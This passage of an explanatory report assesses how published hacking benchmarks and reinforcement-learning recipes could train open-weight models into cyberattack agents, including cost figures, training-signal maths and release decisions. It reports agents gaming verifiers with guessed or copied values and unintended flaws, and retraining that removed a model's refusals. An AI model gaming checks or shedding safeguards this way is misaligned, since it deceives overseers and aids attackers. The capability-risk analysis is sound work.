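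Small size is one obstacle to converting a benchmark into a training environment, because a model trained on only 40 or 41 tasks may memorise the answers instead of learning a general skill. However, CyberGym, which was built to measure hacking ability, has more than twice as many runnable tasks as CTF-Dojo, which was built for training.

Cost is another obstacle, though it wouldn't stop a well-resourced actor. GLM-5.1's attempts at ExploitBench cost $6.49 each on average. At that price, 80,000 attempts, about as many as in the *Nemotron-Cascade 2* software-repair stage, would cost roughly $520,000. This estimate is rough because a commercial provider charged the $6.49, and a team running the model on its own GPUs would pay a different amount.

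Shortcuts that fool the verifier also do more harm in training than in testing. ExploitBench's audit found 429 submissions containing fixed values that agents had guessed or copied from an earlier run. The grader changes those values every time, so none of these submissions earned credit. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used the intended flaw for 120. Wang and colleagues had other AI agents review each success and exclude those that used a different flaw.

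Someone training an attacker might not bother with that filter, since even an unplanned break-in would serve their purpose. But according to ZenML's summary, Brumley argues that a model rewarded for any flaw keeps returning to the easiest one and stops improving. He recommends asking the model for every flaw in a program and rewarding it for distinct discoveries.

Anyone who publishes a complete hacking benchmark also publishes training material, whatever their purpose. Withholding the solutions makes imitation harder but does little against reinforcement learning, which needs only the verifier. Withholding some of the tasks preserves a fair test for later models, but others can still train on the rest. Authors could instead keep the verifier on their own servers and limit how often anyone may use it. That would slow training, but it would also make it harder for other researchers to check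 the results or test their own models.

### How close the exercises come to real attacks

A competition puzzle has a known solution and usually involves a small program with a deliberately planted flaw. An attacker facing a real system doesn't know whether there is a way in. The newer benchmarks use real programs but still give the agent a head start. In ExploitBench, the agent receives the developers' fix, which shows where the flaw was. In ExploitGym, it receives an input that triggers the flaw.

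Standard defences also greatly reduce agents' success. Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym with the main protections switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GLM-5.1's from 4 to 0. ExploitBench keeps the protections on throughout. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws (ZenML's summary of the talk gives 30). GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model tested, did so on one flaw, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own agent software.

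Even full control in these exercises is only part of an attack. ExploitBench doesn't test whether an agent can avoid detection, keep its access or cope with an unknown version of the software, so Lee and Brumley warn against reading its scores as a rate of successful attacks. An attack on an organisation may also require moving from one machine to the next over days while defenders watch. Lee and Brumley cite an evaluation called Incalmo, in which open-source agent systems running on models from 2025 failed to carry out attacks across several machines. The failure shows that such attacks are a harder kind of task, but it is weak evidence of what current agents can do because those models are now old.

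The lack of a reset on live networks may matter more for training. Reinforcement learning relies on starting over thousands of times without consequences. On a live network, a failed attempt can crash a service or alert the staff, and the attacker may not get another. None of the open resources described here penalises an agent for being noticed, so training on them does not reward caution.

This objection is much weaker for widely used software. An attacker who wants to break into a browser can install the same version at home, fail repeatedly, and use only the attempt that worked. This practice closely resembles an ExploitBench episode. But an attacker has no copy of a particular company's internal network to practise on. The exercises can also be harder than real attacks in one respect, since they require the agent to exploit a specific flaw. Real programs usually have several, and the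 agents in ExploitGym often found another way in without being asked. The published environments seem to be reasonable preparation for attacking a known program but poor preparation for a long intrusion.

### What the authors released and their reasons

Most of these papers opt for open release and acknowledge the risk. CTF-Dojo, by Zhuo and colleagues, promises to release its source code and data pipeline under an open-source licence. It accepts that its approach lowers the technical barrier to training attackers, and describes the spread of advanced hacking capabilities as "not only possible but imminent". Cyber-Zero, also by Zhuo and colleagues, calls it "both technically feasible and rapidly approaching". Both papers argue that defenders can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do, and that openness combined with safeguards makes everyone safer, but neither specifies what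 the safeguards should be.

Muzsai and colleagues released Random-Crypto, a collection of cipher puzzles, with their training code. Their safety discussion is about containing the agent during training, after some of its programs used up all the memory and crashed the container. It doesn't cover misuse, which is perhaps understandable for puzzles of this kind.

Lee and Brumley released all of ExploitBench's code and containers, along with transcripts of the publicly available models' attempts. They withheld Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts, according to ZenML's summary, because of a confidentiality agreement and because the model had produced previously unpublished working attacks on valuable targets. Those transcripts would have been the best material for imitation, since the publicly available models rarely got beyond the early stages. Withholding them hinders reinforcement learning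 much less, because the containers and grader are enough for that.

The clearest restriction in ExploitGym was on the models. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under programmes that switch off safety filters for approved security researchers. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task. A developer can apply such filters to a model it hosts, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. GLM-5.1 did decline 23 tasks on safety grounds. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of suitable guardrails to a wider discussion among the parties involved.

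For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues collected training examples from open-weight models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train other models. Training on 486 successful attempts from the open-weight models was enough to raise Qwen3-32B's score by almost half.

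## How far reinforcement learning can lift a given base model

The argument that base models matter more than recipes rests on the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour a model already shows at least occasionally. For the widely used group-based methods, a short calculation shows how rare success can be before training stalls.

### When a group of attempts teaches something

Group relative policy optimisation, usually shortened to GRPO, learns only from a group of attempts that contains at least one success and one failure. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group is whatever remains:

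P(useful group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance that a group is useful | Average attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 20% | 83.2% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this formula to identify a middle range of p, from 0.2 to 0.8, in which at least 83.2% of groups of eight attempts are useful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the bottom row from the formula for the advantage. The training objective may contain other terms, such as a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, but these terms don't push the model towards solving the task.

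Larger groups don't solve this problem. With 64 attempts per group, about 6% of groups are useful at p = 0.1%, but each group costs eight times as much, so a useful one still takes about 1,000 attempts. GLM-5.1's attempts at ExploitBench cost $6.49 on average. At that price, a useful group would cost roughly $6,500, or about $65,000 at p = 0.01%. An actor with a seven-figure budget could pay for some useful groups, but not for the thousands that a training run would use.

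A model's average score also doesn't show how many tasks are useful for training. GLM-5.1 had four successes in ExploitGym. It probably has a real chance on a few tasks and almost none on most, rather than the same small chance on all of them. This is common at the start of training on hard problems. In one example in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every attempt failed in roughly 90% of groups at first.

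Developers usually respond by choosing tasks the model can sometimes solve. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers an agent that operates desktop and web software, describes running at least five attempts per task after supervised fine-tuning and selecting the tasks on which scores varied. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two automatic versions: DAPO discards uninformative groups of attempts after running them, and GRESO tries to predict them beforehand. These filters save computing time but tend to exclude hard tasks that could extend the model's range. A task with a 1% success rate has only about a 5% chance of producing a success in five attempts, so a short screening will usually discard it.

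### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known case that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable but gives them no new abilities. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. Most of the starting models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The comparison used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

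Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a training run that Yue and colleagues followed closely, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

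Training can improve a model on average while leaving it almost unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is about 92%. Training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to 0.01%, because the model has settled on an approach that doesn't suit the second problem. Average pass@1 is now 45%, but pass@256 has dropped to about 51%, because the model rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

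Hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem will produce some lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

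Other work supports their account. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, across their combined benchmarks, models lost verified solutions to more questions after training than they gained. Some of the benefit is even available without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a method by Karan and Du that samples from an untrained model, favouring answers to which it already assigns high probability. They reported results close to GRPO's on a standard mathematics test. If a different way of sampling can nearly match a training run, the training probably didn't add much knowledge.

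Yue and colleagues ran six reinforcement learning algorithms in the same framework and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 (its success rate on a single attempt) fell short of the untrained model's pass@256 (the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts). On the main test set, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. The choice of algorithm, which is the easiest part of a recipe to publish, made almost no difference. But a gap of over 40 points also means that the models could already solve many problems that training had not made reliable, so there can be a lot of room for improvement even if training cannot extend the range of problems a model can solve.

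Reinforcement learning can also lift a model past this ceiling on some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gains did not show in the total. When the training updates came only from the hardest category of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

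Part of the dispute is about definitions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" to mean making already accessible behaviour more reliable, and "creation" to mean extending what the model can reach. But no finite test can show that a behaviour is out of reach. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that makes the problem reliably solvable therefore counts as creation for someone who can run only 256 attempts, but as elicitation for someone who can run 100,000.

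### What the base model has to contain

Some researchers reply that Yue and colleagues trained for too short a time or on the wrong problems. The usual example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that ProRL brought substantial gains on artificial reasoning tasks that base models handle badly. ProRL differed from the usual mathematics experiments in both length of training and type of task, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

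Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran a more controlled test by pretraining their own base model, because nobody outside the large laboratories knows exactly what a commercial one was trained on. Their model was tiny, with 100 million parameters, and they pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic story problems that each took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained it with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

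The results depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems with up to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. In the best-matched cases, pass@128 rose by as much as 42%. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked much less well, because the model almost never solved one.

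In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much of one type of story the base model saw in pretraining, using only the simplest problems, with two operations each. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to handle such stories. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. The model needed the basic skills from pretraining but could learn to combine them during reinforcement learning.

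If hacking works in a similar way, a base model that knows how programs, networks and common flaws behave may be able to learn attacks that it has never carried out in full. Base models are trained on a great deal of code and technical writing, so they probably have much of this knowledge. But the 1% threshold itself shouldn't be carried over, because it comes from a model thousands of times smaller than the ones in use, trained on arithmetic problems about zoo animals.

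Real model families also respond differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, under the same reinforcement learning. Qwen improved dramatically as it began to check its work more and abandon failing approaches. Llama showed few of these habits at any point. Qwen already showed them substantially more often before training, so the likely explanation is that the reward had little to strengthen in Llama.

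Later work suggests that extra training can remove this difference. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe an experiment in which other researchers trained Llama models on structured reasoning text before reinforcement learning. These models then did about as well as stronger Qwen ones. This intermediate stage, called mid-training, usually works like pretraining but on a narrower selection of text. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's own experiments, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same amount of computing. A weak base model is therefore a fixed limit only for a team that can't do mid-training or doesn't have suitable text.

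*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) combines these findings into a test that a developer could run before training. It measures how often the model produces a complete solution and checks whether the model can carry out each part when someone else puts the parts together. If both results are good, reinforcement learning can amplify the model's existing ability. If the model can't carry out the parts, it needs more teaching first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail completely when a model could do every part but never produced the whole, because no attempt earned a reward. In those experiments, a modest number of worked examples of the combined task was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

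### Tasks that take many steps

All of these experiments test models on problems they answer in one go. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the base model's limits remain "largely unbreached" for agents too, because agents have a huge number of possible actions and receive few rewards. But there is a reason to expect agents to gain more from reinforcement learning.

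Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 98%, it completes the task 13% of the time. In 64 attempts, the original agent has a 0.2% chance of at least one success and the trained agent over 99.9%. The usual pass@k test would count this as a new capability, although the original agent could already perform every step.

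*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. With one attempt at each, the base model solved 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where the trained model did better with one attempt and the base model did better with many.

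Zhai and colleagues present this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If training had no effect, so that gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still happen more than a fifth of the time. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than supervised fine-tuning on this task, at least with the demonstrations they used. They trained another copy of the model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the sequential questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved.

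A broader study by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, supports the same conclusion. They trained agents for programming, tool use, database queries and a simple navigation game. The trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose, but their individual decisions were no better. In identical situations, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in the game.

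The trained agent's advantage appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action and let both agents continue, the trained agent chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time and finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained agent. With only a few turns to recover, the trained agent's lead shrank, and sometimes the untrained agent did better.

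This matters for hacking because the benefit depends on being able to repair mistakes, which often isn't possible on a live network. Training that rewards only the final outcome could encourage careless early steps. As training continued on the programming tasks, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues found that varying the number of turns allowed during training reduced this problem, so the problem may not last.

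Results on realistic computer work are more mixed. In *SWE-Master* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of a 32-billion-parameter software-repair agent on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%. Most of that gain disappeared when the agent had eight attempts per bug (70.2% without reinforcement learning, 70.8% with it), which looks like elicitation. In *T1* (2026), a command-line agent gained more. It solved 20.0% of the tasks in a hard test set before training, 28.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.0% after reinforcement learning, slightly ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the agent could already have solved the extra tasks with more attempts. *Endless Terminals* (2026) also reports steady gains from reinforcement learning on automatically generated command-line tasks, whatever the model's size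 or initial skill.

SWE-Master also allows several recipes to be compared on one downloadable model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The earlier scores come from a table in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). All scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified bugs repaired, with one attempt per bug.

| Agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Before training | After training |
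|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 7.0 | 34.4 |
| Skywork-SWE | 6.4 | 38.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| SWE-Master, supervised fine-tuning only | not given | 57.8 |
| SWE-Master, with reinforcement learning | not given | 61.4 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable because the agents used different software around the model, but a range from 20.6% to 61.4% is too wide to fit the idea that the starting model determines the result. Most of the improvement, however, didn't come from reinforcement learning. The first four agents learned from a stronger model's demonstrations, and in SWE-Master reinforcement learning added only the last 3.6 points. The ceiling argument is therefore more convincing for reinforcement learning alone than for post-training as a whole.

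### Why greater reliability can still add risk

Training that only elicits a model's existing skills can still make it more dangerous when an attacker has a limited number of attempts. An attacker who can try as often as they like gains little from such training except lower costs. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is already 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%.

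Many attackers aren't in that position. The table compares agents with 5% and 50% success rates in four simple situations.

| Attacker's situation | Success with the 5% agent | Success with the 50% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 64 free attempts | 96% | Almost 100% |
| One attempt | 5% | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, each failure having a 50% chance of ending the attack | 10% | 67% |
| Five stages in a row, one attempt at each | 0.00003% | 3% |

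The last row has the largest difference because the chances of completing each stage multiply. The weaker agent would complete all five stages about once in three million tries, but 83% of the time if it could retry each stage 64 times. How much training adds therefore depends heavily on where the attacker can practise or retry and where they get only one chance.

The 96% figure is probably too high for most targets. It holds only if attempts are independent, but a model often repeats the same mistake. An average success rate of 5% could also mean that the model always succeeds against one target in twenty and never against the others, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Repeated sampling is therefore a weaker substitute for training than the pass@k argument implies.

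The value of a training recipe also depends on how many targets an attacker has. For the cheap attacks on thousands of targets that Zhuo, Ding and colleagues expect, a downloaded model may be good enough without further training. A recipe that only increases reliability would matter more to an attacker trying to break into a single organisation.

### Ways round the ceiling

Plain reinforcement learning fails on tasks that a model never solves, but developers can often change the tasks, the reward or the model. One option is to reward partial progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested this on families of programming problems on which the model had no successes. At first, the model was rewarded for the share of tests that its program passed. After about 100 training steps, the score levelled off, and fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test. But the model had improved enough to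 learn from a reward for complete solutions only. After a long period of exploration with this new reward, it suddenly found the right strategy, and pass@k rose by almost 100 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never create a capability. It also shows that a model can earn partial credit without getting any closer to a full solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that had been deliberately trained away from the right answer. With partial rewards, the model's average score rose to about 0.6, but it never produced an exact match. Training on ExploitBench's graded score could likewise produce many half-finished attacks and few complete ones.

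Step-by-step scoring can also help agents. *TRCA* (2026) describes a method that judges each step by a set of criteria, so a group of attempts can still provide a training signal when all of them fail. Judging the steps correctly is difficult. Zhu and colleagues found that exact scores for individual steps made training much more robust in their simple game, where a computer can calculate the best move. On a more realistic tool-use benchmark without such scores, the step-level methods they tried did no better than GRPO when turns were scarce.

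A second approach is to begin with easier tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a task in which a model has to find a path through a branching network. At first, the model earned no reward on the hardest version. When the researchers mixed in smaller networks, it learned to solve those and eventually mastered the hardest version too. The researchers suggest that the easy tasks taught skills, such as returning from a dead end, that made the model more likely to find a full solution by chance. A related method, in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), gives the model the beginning of a known solution and lets it finish. This allowed the model to learn from a substantial fraction of the problems it had been unable to solve.

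For hacking, published competition puzzles could serve as the easier tasks, but a team might still run out of suitable ones as its model improves.

The third approach is to show the model how to do the task first. Cai and colleagues gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the weaker model's limits, and then used reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds. Averaged over the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This suggests that a few well-chosen demonstrations can help a lot. But the new ideas came partly from the stronger model, so the result is evidence about combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning more than about what reinforcement learning can discover. Training on a stronger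 model's recorded work is also a separate way to build a capable agent.

Finally, a team can start from a better model. If a stronger base raises the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 5%, the share of useful groups of eight rises from 0.8% to 34%, so the same recipe gets about 40 times as many useful groups from the same number of attempts. But a larger model won't necessarily succeed more often. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama generally showed more of the helpful reasoning habits than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

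Stronger open models also make old recipes more useful. A team that gets no successes today can keep the published code and tasks and try again with the next release, without learning anything new about training. The base model does limit what a team can achieve, but for anyone who relies on downloaded weights, that limit rises whenever a developer releases a stronger open model.

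## Experiments that trained open models for security tasks

Several research teams have trained downloadable models on hacking exercises and measured how much they improved. A university team made a model with 4 billion parameters almost perfectly reliable at one kind of attack for about $121 of computing. OpenAI trained a model roughly thirty times larger with its in-house methods, but that model's hacking scores hardly changed.

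### A small agent for $121

The small model, PrivEsc-LLM, comes from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), a study at TU Wien in Vienna. It performs privilege escalation, the stage of an attack in which an intruder with an ordinary account on a computer gains full administrator rights. In each exercise, the agent logs in to a fresh Linux machine and looks for a mistake in its setup, such as a password left in a file. It succeeds if it reads a random secret that only the administrator can open.

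The team wrote generators for ten kinds of mistake. Each generator can produce any number of machines with different usernames, passwords and file names. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 2,000 successful attacks on these machines by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model. They then trained Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for gaining administrator rights.

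For the final test, the team used 12 machines from an older benchmark and kept them out of training. Ten contain kinds of mistake that the model had practised on, but the team had removed those machines' specific programs, passwords and file locations from the generators. The untrained model could already solve the eleventh. The twelfth has a weakness involving Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, and the team deliberately left all weaknesses of that kind out of training.

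Every model made ten attempts at each machine, with a limit of 20 rounds. A round is one call to the model plus whatever commands it issues. The costs below include failed attempts.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Qwen3 4B, after supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% | 0.3 cents |
| PrivEsc-LLM, after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 0.2 cents |
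| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | 1.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the source of the examples | 99.2% | 0.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 17.6 cents |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, 38 of the 52 points. Reinforcement learning then cut the number of failed runs from 25 to 8 out of 120. On two machines, the fine-tuned model had often run out of rounds partway through an attack, and after reinforcement learning it succeeded every time. This second gain looks like elicitation, since the model was already solving those machines about half the time.

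The trained agent was also fast, succeeding in 78.3% of runs with only five rounds, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also depended less on its instructions. In a separate check, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7% when the team cut its instructions to the bare task, while PrivEsc-LLM's rate stayed between 88% and 92% with either version.

In the same check, tripling the untrained model's limit to 60 rounds raised its success rate only from 42.1% to 47.5%. Normann and colleagues don't report how many machines the untrained model would have solved at least once in many fresh attempts, so it's unclear from their results whether training extended what the model could do or only made it more reliable at what it could already do.

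### What the price leaves out

The $121 covers about 53 GPU-hours at $2.29 each. It excludes the researchers' time and the cost of collecting the demonstrations, comparing methods, tuning and testing. The four full reinforcement learning runs that the team compared would have cost roughly $1,400 at the same speed and price. Even with several such extras, a small company or a determined individual could probably afford the computing.

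Someone who follows the finished recipe can skip those comparisons. This saves perhaps a few thousand dollars of computing, which would hardly matter to a well-resourced actor. The saving in skilled work may matter more, because some of the team's choices made a large difference. The team prepared the demonstrations in six ways, and success on generated test machines ranged from 51.4% to 73.2%. The four reward designs, by contrast, all peaked between 87% and 90%. A competent team working without the paper might have found the best way of preparing demonstrations anyway, so the 22-point range is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of that advice than to an estimate of it.

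A bigger problem for the claim that published recipes spread dangerous capabilities is that DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that supplied the demonstrations, is free to download and solved 99.2% of the runs without any of this training. The recipe therefore produced a weaker attacker than DeepSeek, but a much smaller one. PrivEsc-LLM takes up 8 gigabytes and runs on one consumer graphics card, while DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes. When PrivEsc-LLM runs locally, no outside company sees the work, which is useful to a firm with sensitive data and would be equally useful to an intruder.

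The savings from the training depend heavily on which model the alternative is. Normann and colleagues calculate that the training pays for itself after about 700 successful attacks if the alternative is paying for Claude Opus 4.7, and after about 47,000 if it is paying for DeepSeek V4 Flash at its commercial price.

The team released the trained model along with the code and data, so anyone who wants this skill can download the model. The recipe matters mainly for people who want to train a different skill. The researchers expect the recipe to work for other tasks with a clear automatic test, such as reproducing a program crash. They defend the release by saying that the agent uses only well-documented mistakes and that other researchers can check the results.

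### Targets that an attacker can reset

Training is only one way to improve an agent, and whether it is the best way depends partly on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish "non-stateful" targets, which an attacker can return to their starting state, from "stateful" ones, which an attacker can't. A copy of a program on the attacker's own computer can be reset, but a company's login page usually can't. It may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and the site may block the attacker's address after a clumsy attack.

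An attacker can keep trying against a target that can be reset. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking puzzles at least once. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded attacker who privately searches public code for flaws. That many attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

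Wei and colleagues allowed their hypothetical adversary 8 GPU-hours, worth less than $36, and no help from a stronger model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and solved 58% of 36 test puzzles in a single attempt. For self-training, they had the agent attempt 54 practice puzzles and fine-tuned it on its 33 successes. The fine-tuned agent did better on the test puzzles than the original, which is notable for so few examples. Training for twice as long made its attempts too similar to one another, so it gained less from retrying.

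Another method, prompt refinement, left the model unchanged. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and wrote advice for the next one. On resettable targets, this did better than every other method the team tried, including self-training. Much of its advantage over self-training came from having more tries. Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, which left enough for at most three more tries at the puzzles, while prompt refinement allowed up to 15.

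The headline gain of over 40% compares many attempts with one. After ten attempts per puzzle, prompt refinement left an average of 6.7 of the 36 puzzles unsolved and plain repetition left 7.3, so nearly all of the gain came from retrying. A single-attempt score can therefore badly understate how well a cheap agent will do against a target that can be reset.

Later work found a larger benefit from changing the software around a model. In *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent diagnoses its failures and rewrites its own instructions, tools and reference notes. The researchers tested four open models on competition puzzles, simulated break-ins and known flaws in real software. Without self-revision, 16 attempts solved only 1.4 percentage points more than four. With the same limit of 16 attempts, the self-revising agent solved 13.6 points more than plain repetition, averaged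 over all the models and test sets. This comparison doesn't count the extra computing used for diagnosis and rewriting. Still, the researchers did not change any model's weights, and they released their software, so an outsider can use it to get a much better hacking agent out of an existing model without a training recipe or a GPU cluster.

The case for training is stronger when an attacker can't reset the target, because retrying is no longer possible but self-training can be done in advance on practice copies. Wei and colleagues assume that an adversary can study the victim's system from outside and build such copies, though copying a company's internal network this way will often be difficult.

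The ranking also depends on the number of targets. Prompt refinement in this experiment cost up to a dollar per puzzle, and an attacker would have to pay again for every new target, whereas a trained model can be reused at no extra cost. With 36 puzzles and 8 GPU-hours, the one-off cost of training is a serious disadvantage, but thousands of similar targets could easily reverse the ranking.

### Why OpenAI's model barely improved

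OpenAI's study approached the question from the other end, by looking for the most harm that a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty, and kept the professional-level puzzles for testing. (Normann and colleagues write that they know of no earlier project that used automatically verified reinforcement learning on an interactive security task, but this one did so a year before theirs.)

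The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed OpenAI's closed model o3. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. Access to a web browser, with pages containing solutions blocked, didn't help. The trained model didn't use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

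The earlier agent training of gpt-oss partly explains the contrast with PrivEsc-LLM, since Qwen3 4B solved fewer than half of its tests at the start and had more room to improve. But gpt-oss still had plenty of room to improve on professional puzzles, so this can't be the whole explanation.

How closely the training tasks match the test probably matters at least as much. Normann and colleagues could generate unlimited practice machines with the same kinds of mistake as ten of their twelve tests. OpenAI's researchers had 264 assorted puzzles and tested whether training on easier ones would help with harder ones. They describe their training set as small, with good coverage of cryptography and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with a better set of tasks might have improved the same model more. The margins of error on some tests were also several percentage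 points wide, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

Training on biology questions with a web browser, by contrast, produced substantial gains on several written tests, but most of these came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined them all. After training, the model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Someone who retrained gpt-oss this way would mainly have gained access to knowledge the model already had or could look up.

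According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers accepted these results before the release and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

The study is a better guide to the risk than a test of the released model alone, but the name "worst case" is too strong. The training set was narrow and the researchers used simple tools. They say that more elaborate agent software could have raised the scores. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already get from those models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now recommends this kind of test as a necessary step before any open-weight release. However, *The 2026 Singapore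 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model could do after realistic tampering.

### Skills that don't carry over

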